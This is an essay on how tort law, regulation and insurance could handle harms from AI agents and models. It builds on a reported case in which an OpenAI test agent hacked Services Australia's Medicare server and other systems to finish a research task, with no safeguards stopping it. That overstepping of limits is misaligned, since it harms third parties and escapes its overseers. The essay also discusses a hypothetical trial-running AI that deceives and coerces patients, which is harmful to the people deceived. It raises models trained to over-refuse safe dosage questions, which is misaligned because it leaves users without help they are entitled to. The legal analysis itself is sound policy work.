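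*Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names during a test run. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws.

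Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), relaying *The Guardian*, reports that the agent also got into three other systems and that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. As of early December 2026, no civil suit over the breach was known.

### Who could sue, and for what

Services Australia is the obvious plaintiff, and it could make a good case that OpenAI was negligent. Negligence requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company that gives an agent internet access without the usual safeguards can foresee that the agent may try to get round a website's security. The agent's failed attempt on the other agency also gave any monitoring system a chance to stop it before it reached Medicare.

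The duty of care is a bigger problem, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss and Services Australia seems to have lost only staff time and the cost of repairs. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), Australia's High Court allowed a claim for purely financial loss by potato growers who lost a valuable market after a company supplied diseased seed to a nearby farm. It did so partly because the growers could not have protected themselves. Services Australia could have protected itself by fixing the flaw in its server, and a court could reduce any damages for the agency's failure to do so.

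Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap the "remedial black-hole problem". A person who broke into the server would have committed a legal wrong, but software can't commit one, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty of care over the release of agents that behave as human wrongdoers would, but a court would have to stretch even that duty to cover this agent, because OpenAI had not released it. A product liability claim would also fail, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agent to anyone.

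Agency law adds little, because software can't be an agent in the legal sense. OpenAI is responsible for its employees, so it would be liable if a researcher carelessly gave the AI agent too much access. Some scholars would go further and hold developers responsible for a model's "torts", as they would be for an employee's. A court would then have to decide how a reasonable AI agent behaves, which is easy in a case of hacking but much harder for a bad judgement call halfway through a six-hour research task.

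Most of the facts a court would need are in OpenAI's records. The court would have to know what limits the agent's instructions placed on it, why OpenAI had removed the safeguards, whether agents had tried to break into other websites in earlier runs, and whether anything raised an alarm that night. The four weeks between OpenAI's internal report and its email could support a separate negligence claim, but the delay caused a loss only if somebody else used the same flaw in the meantime.

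The analysis changes if a customer runs the agent. Suppose a market research firm rents the agent and gives it the same task, and the agent breaks into the same portal. The agent is now a commercial product, so the agency can allege a design defect against the developer, though it would still face the rule on financial loss. The agency can also sue the firm, whose liability would depend on what access it gave the agent and whether it knew of earlier break-ins. The firm may have a contract claim of its own. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on eggs he had not told it to buy.

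Agents make the plaintiff's job easier in one respect. Tesla could put two-thirds of the blame on a driver, and CoreLogic could point to the landlord who made the decision. When an agent works alone for hours, often no person acts between the developer's or deployer's choices and the harm.

The Australian government's response largely avoids the problem of proving loss. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) describes plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. That is close to a negligence test, but a prosecutor would not need a plaintiff who had lost money.

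### Large-scale harm under existing law

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND report for developers and policymakers, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) consider what American courts would do if a model caused harm across many states. They conclude that developers already face considerable liability, because the duty to take reasonable care applies to them by default. Courts treat industry practice as strong evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer that skips dangerous-capability tests that most of its competitors run risks liability as well as physical harm.

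The report is less certain about liability for misuse, such as when someone uses a model to attack a power grid. Most American courts hold a company liable for carelessly enabling a third party's foreseeable wrong, but judges disagree about how foreseeable it must be. AI companies have publicly discussed such attacks and taken precautions against them, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen one. The lack of similar past attacks would count in the developer's favour. The report predicts that states will disagree, as they do about guns, and warns that the resulting suits could bankrupt a developer.

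Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence law is weaker than this suggests. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares a developer to the driver of an SUV who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Weil expects a court to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a system nobody fully understands. *Walters* gives his view some support, since the judge refused to treat releasing an error-prone chatbot as negligence in itself.

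### Paying for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI comes from catastrophes after which no court could make anyone pay. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages that would make companies pay for the risk of such catastrophes earlier, when a smaller, related harm reveals it.

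His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug, and some become seriously ill and sue. A more capable system that was just as prone to deceiving people to complete its task might have hidden this fault until it could do far more damage. The company would have to pay for that risk on top of ordinary compensation.

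In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, as a reasonable company would have estimated it when it trained or deployed the system.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm of the kind courts can compensate.
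- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the figure Weil uses. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each, roughly what US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss, N, is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. If the compensable harm totals $200 million and one patient suffered $2 million of it, her share is 1 percent. If her link to the catastrophic risk, E_P, were average, she would receive $800 million in punitive damages. If it were 0.2 and the average were 0.5, she would receive $320 million.

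Without the last part of the formula, a company could pay less by preventing the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this risk and says the link between the two harms must be weighted heavily.

### What a jury would have to know

The patient's award depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million estimate. She should get $80 million if the true chance were one in ten million, but $8 billion if it were one in 100,000. Weil suggests testing whether a model is capable of causing each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N. He accepts that this is difficult and asks safety researchers for help. Existing tests probably could not distinguish a risk of one in a million from one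 in ten million, and two honest experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten.

Outsiders also lack the information to challenge a company's own figure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for others to verify their claims or establish liability.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times compensation and said few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. The patient's award would be 400 times her compensation. Weil could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld an award of 526 times compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held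 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would include almost everyone killed in a catastrophe.

Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A legislature still could not override the constitutional limits, but it could charge developers a fee for the risks they create. That would avoid awarding $800 million to one patient, but it would be closer to regulation than to tort law.

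Weil's proposal also depends on enough smaller incidents occurring as warnings. He calculates that if 1,000 occur for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable loss. If only ten occur, the multiple falls to ten. With a biggest insurable loss of $1 billion, those limits would be $1 trillion and $10 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would exceed both, costing $10 trillion at the value per life used above.

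In the Medicare breach, an agent hacked a government server to finish a research task, which is just the sort of warning Weil has in mind. But the formula also requires a plaintiff with compensable damages, and the breach seems to have caused little loss that anyone could sue over.

### When looking for danger creates evidence

Liability can also discourage developers from studying the risks they create, because a company that measures a new danger may be producing the main evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits, because the public depends on these companies to discover what their models might do. Weil's formula partly deals with the problem, since N includes what a reasonable company should have known. That works for familiar dangers, but if nobody has described a danger yet, a court would struggle to determine what the company would have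 found if it had looked.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If each such discovery could cost a company billions, its lawyers might well advise it not to search again. Workday faced a milder version of this problem, because it could keep its bias tests secret only by running them through lawyers.

### Dynamite, tigers and language models

Weil also wants courts to hold developers of advanced AI liable for harm even when they weren't careless. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even after taking every reasonable precaution, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Courts could put the training and deployment of powerful, poorly understood systems in the same category without waiting for a statute. Developers would then have to consider whether to deploy a system at all, a decision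 courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

Ramakrishnan doubts that advanced AI fits the category of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts apply the category to people who use dangerous things, and have generally refused to apply it to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. The American Law Institute's current guidance also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous capabilities may soon be common. The line would also be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may be abnormally dangerous, but finding flaws in code is both a step in such an attack and an ordinary part of a programmer's job.

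Ramakrishnan also worries that developers would withhold useful answers. A developer that had to pay every time someone misused correct information about a medicine's safe dose might train its model to refuse most questions about doses. The pharmacy's customer with a toothache would then get no answer instead of a wrong one. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the beneficial uses. Ramakrishnan thinks no subsidy could be precise enough, because it would have to reward particular answers in particular situations. His argument is persuasive for everyday chatbots but weaker for the few capabilities that could kill thousands of people, because most users lose nothing when a model refuses those requests.

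They also disagree about companies that can't pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Developer's expected cost if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
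| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures. Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic ones, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Negligence can produce a better result, because a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. If courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million on them and avoids liability, which is cheaper than the $60 million the basic measures would cost it.

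But Ramakrishnan's example also shows a limit to his argument. If courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would be cheaper to take only the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability only when reasonable care costs less than the developer expects to lose without it.

### Models that nobody can recall

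Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and modify it. After the Raines sued, OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model can't correct or monitor the copies other people hold. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards with modest technical skill.

A negligence case would therefore focus on the decision to release. A court could ask whether the developer had tested the model with its safeguards removed, since someone was bound to remove them, and whether it had first given access to a smaller group. Strict product liability may not apply if the developer gave the model away. The EU's new directive, for example, excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

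Causation becomes harder to prove with each modification to a model. Suppose a developer gives a model's weights to a university, which carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for a somewhat modified model, but he accepts that some effects are too remote. For example, if one company's release helps its competitors catch up, and one of them then rushes out a dangerous product, people harmed by that product can't realistically sue the first company.

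There are good reasons not to impose so much liability that developers stop releasing open weights. Open weights let independent researchers examine how a model works, which they usually can't do through a company's website, and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. A court deciding whether a release was careless can weigh these benefits, but under strict liability they would be irrelevant. Still, a developer that knows it can't undo a release should need better evidence of safety than one that can switch its model off the next day.

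### When regulation works better

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Developers understand their models better than any official does, which mostly favours liability over regulation. Weil adds that no regulator can yet write rules that would make advanced AI safe, short of banning models above a certain level of capability. But a regulator can require outside tests or prompt reporting of incidents without knowing how a model should be designed. Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check that companies investigate their risks properly.

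Regulation suits catastrophes better than lawsuits do because a company may be unable to pay for the damage, but this reason doesn't extend to a false accusation against a radio host. Regulation also suits hidden harms, since people who don't know about a harm are unlikely to sue over it. Services Australia, for example, learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. Where harm is rare, lawsuits cost less to run, because a court acts only after an injury while a regulator must inspect careful companies as well.

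Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. Regulators know too little, and some companies escape suit or can't pay damages. Advanced AI seems to have both problems, which is a good reason to use both liability and regulation.

Writers on AI still disagree about whether tort law or regulation should come first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about harms a company can pay for. For larger harms, his plan needs juries to estimate tiny probabilities, which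 a regulator with access to the models would be better placed to do.

### Companies run by software

In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. No law creating it was known to have passed by early December. The proposal matters beyond Delaware because about two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are incorporated there.

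Legal personality could help victims. If software runs a business and nobody is clearly in charge, an injured customer may not know whom to sue. A registered company gives her a named defendant that can own property, hold insurance and appear in court.

It could also protect the people who profit from the business. If someone sets up an AI-run firm with $100,000, withdraws the profits each month, and the firm causes $10 million in injuries, the victims might recover little. The same could happen with an ordinary company, whose shareholders already have limited liability, but a human manager who personally commits a tort is liable for it even when acting for the company. A firm where software makes every decision may have no such manager.

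Garcia tried to hold Character.AI's founders liable by arguing that they dominated the company and had left it a shell. This would be harder to argue against owners who can truthfully say they never gave the software an instruction. The law could reduce the danger by requiring such firms to hold enough capital or insurance, and by stating that the developer and the owners remain liable for their own carelessness. Without these conditions, Delaware would give owners roughly the defence that the tribunal refused Air Canada.

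### Safe harbours and compulsory insurance

A safe harbour protects a company from some kinds of liability if the company meets set conditions. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, lists safe harbours among six tools for managing AI's risks. A company that doesn't know what a jury will consider reasonable may be too cautious or ignore the question. With a clear list of tests and safeguards, it knows what to spend money on, and an inspector can check compliance before anyone is hurt.

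In 2024, Anthropic told California legislators that developers should share liability for a catastrophe if their failure to follow best practices contributed to it. Weil objected that following the best known practices may not make a powerful model safe, because nobody has solved the underlying technical problems. A company that met those standards would have no reason to delay a model it knew to be dangerous. A fixed list of practices would also go out of date quickly.

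A safe harbour for reporting is easier to defend. The Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Developers would still be liable for the harm, but they would have less reason to avoid looking for problems. The protection would have to be limited to the report itself, or developers could hide damaging evidence by putting it in a report.

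Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not train or deploy a model that no insurer would cover. The decision would then rest partly with an insurer, which loses money if the developer is too optimistic. Unlike damages, the requirement would take effect before any harm occurred, and founders could not avoid it by selling their shares early.

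Insurers may be unable to price the risk of advanced AI. Car insurance works because insurers have data on millions of accidents, which mostly happen independently. A fault in a widely used AI model could injure people everywhere at the same time, and there are no past AI catastrophes to base a premium on. If insurers refused to offer cover, mandatory insurance would act as a ban, and if they charged very high prices, only the largest developers could continue.

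The United States addressed a similar problem for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires plant operators to carry insurance but caps their total liability. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would remove the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. That follows if the aim is deterrence, but insurers may not take part without a cap. The required coverage could then be modest, and regulation could address the harms that exceed it. Even modest coverage would help people with ordinary injury claims against a company like Character.AI, who would otherwise have to rely on whatever remained if the company went bankrupt.
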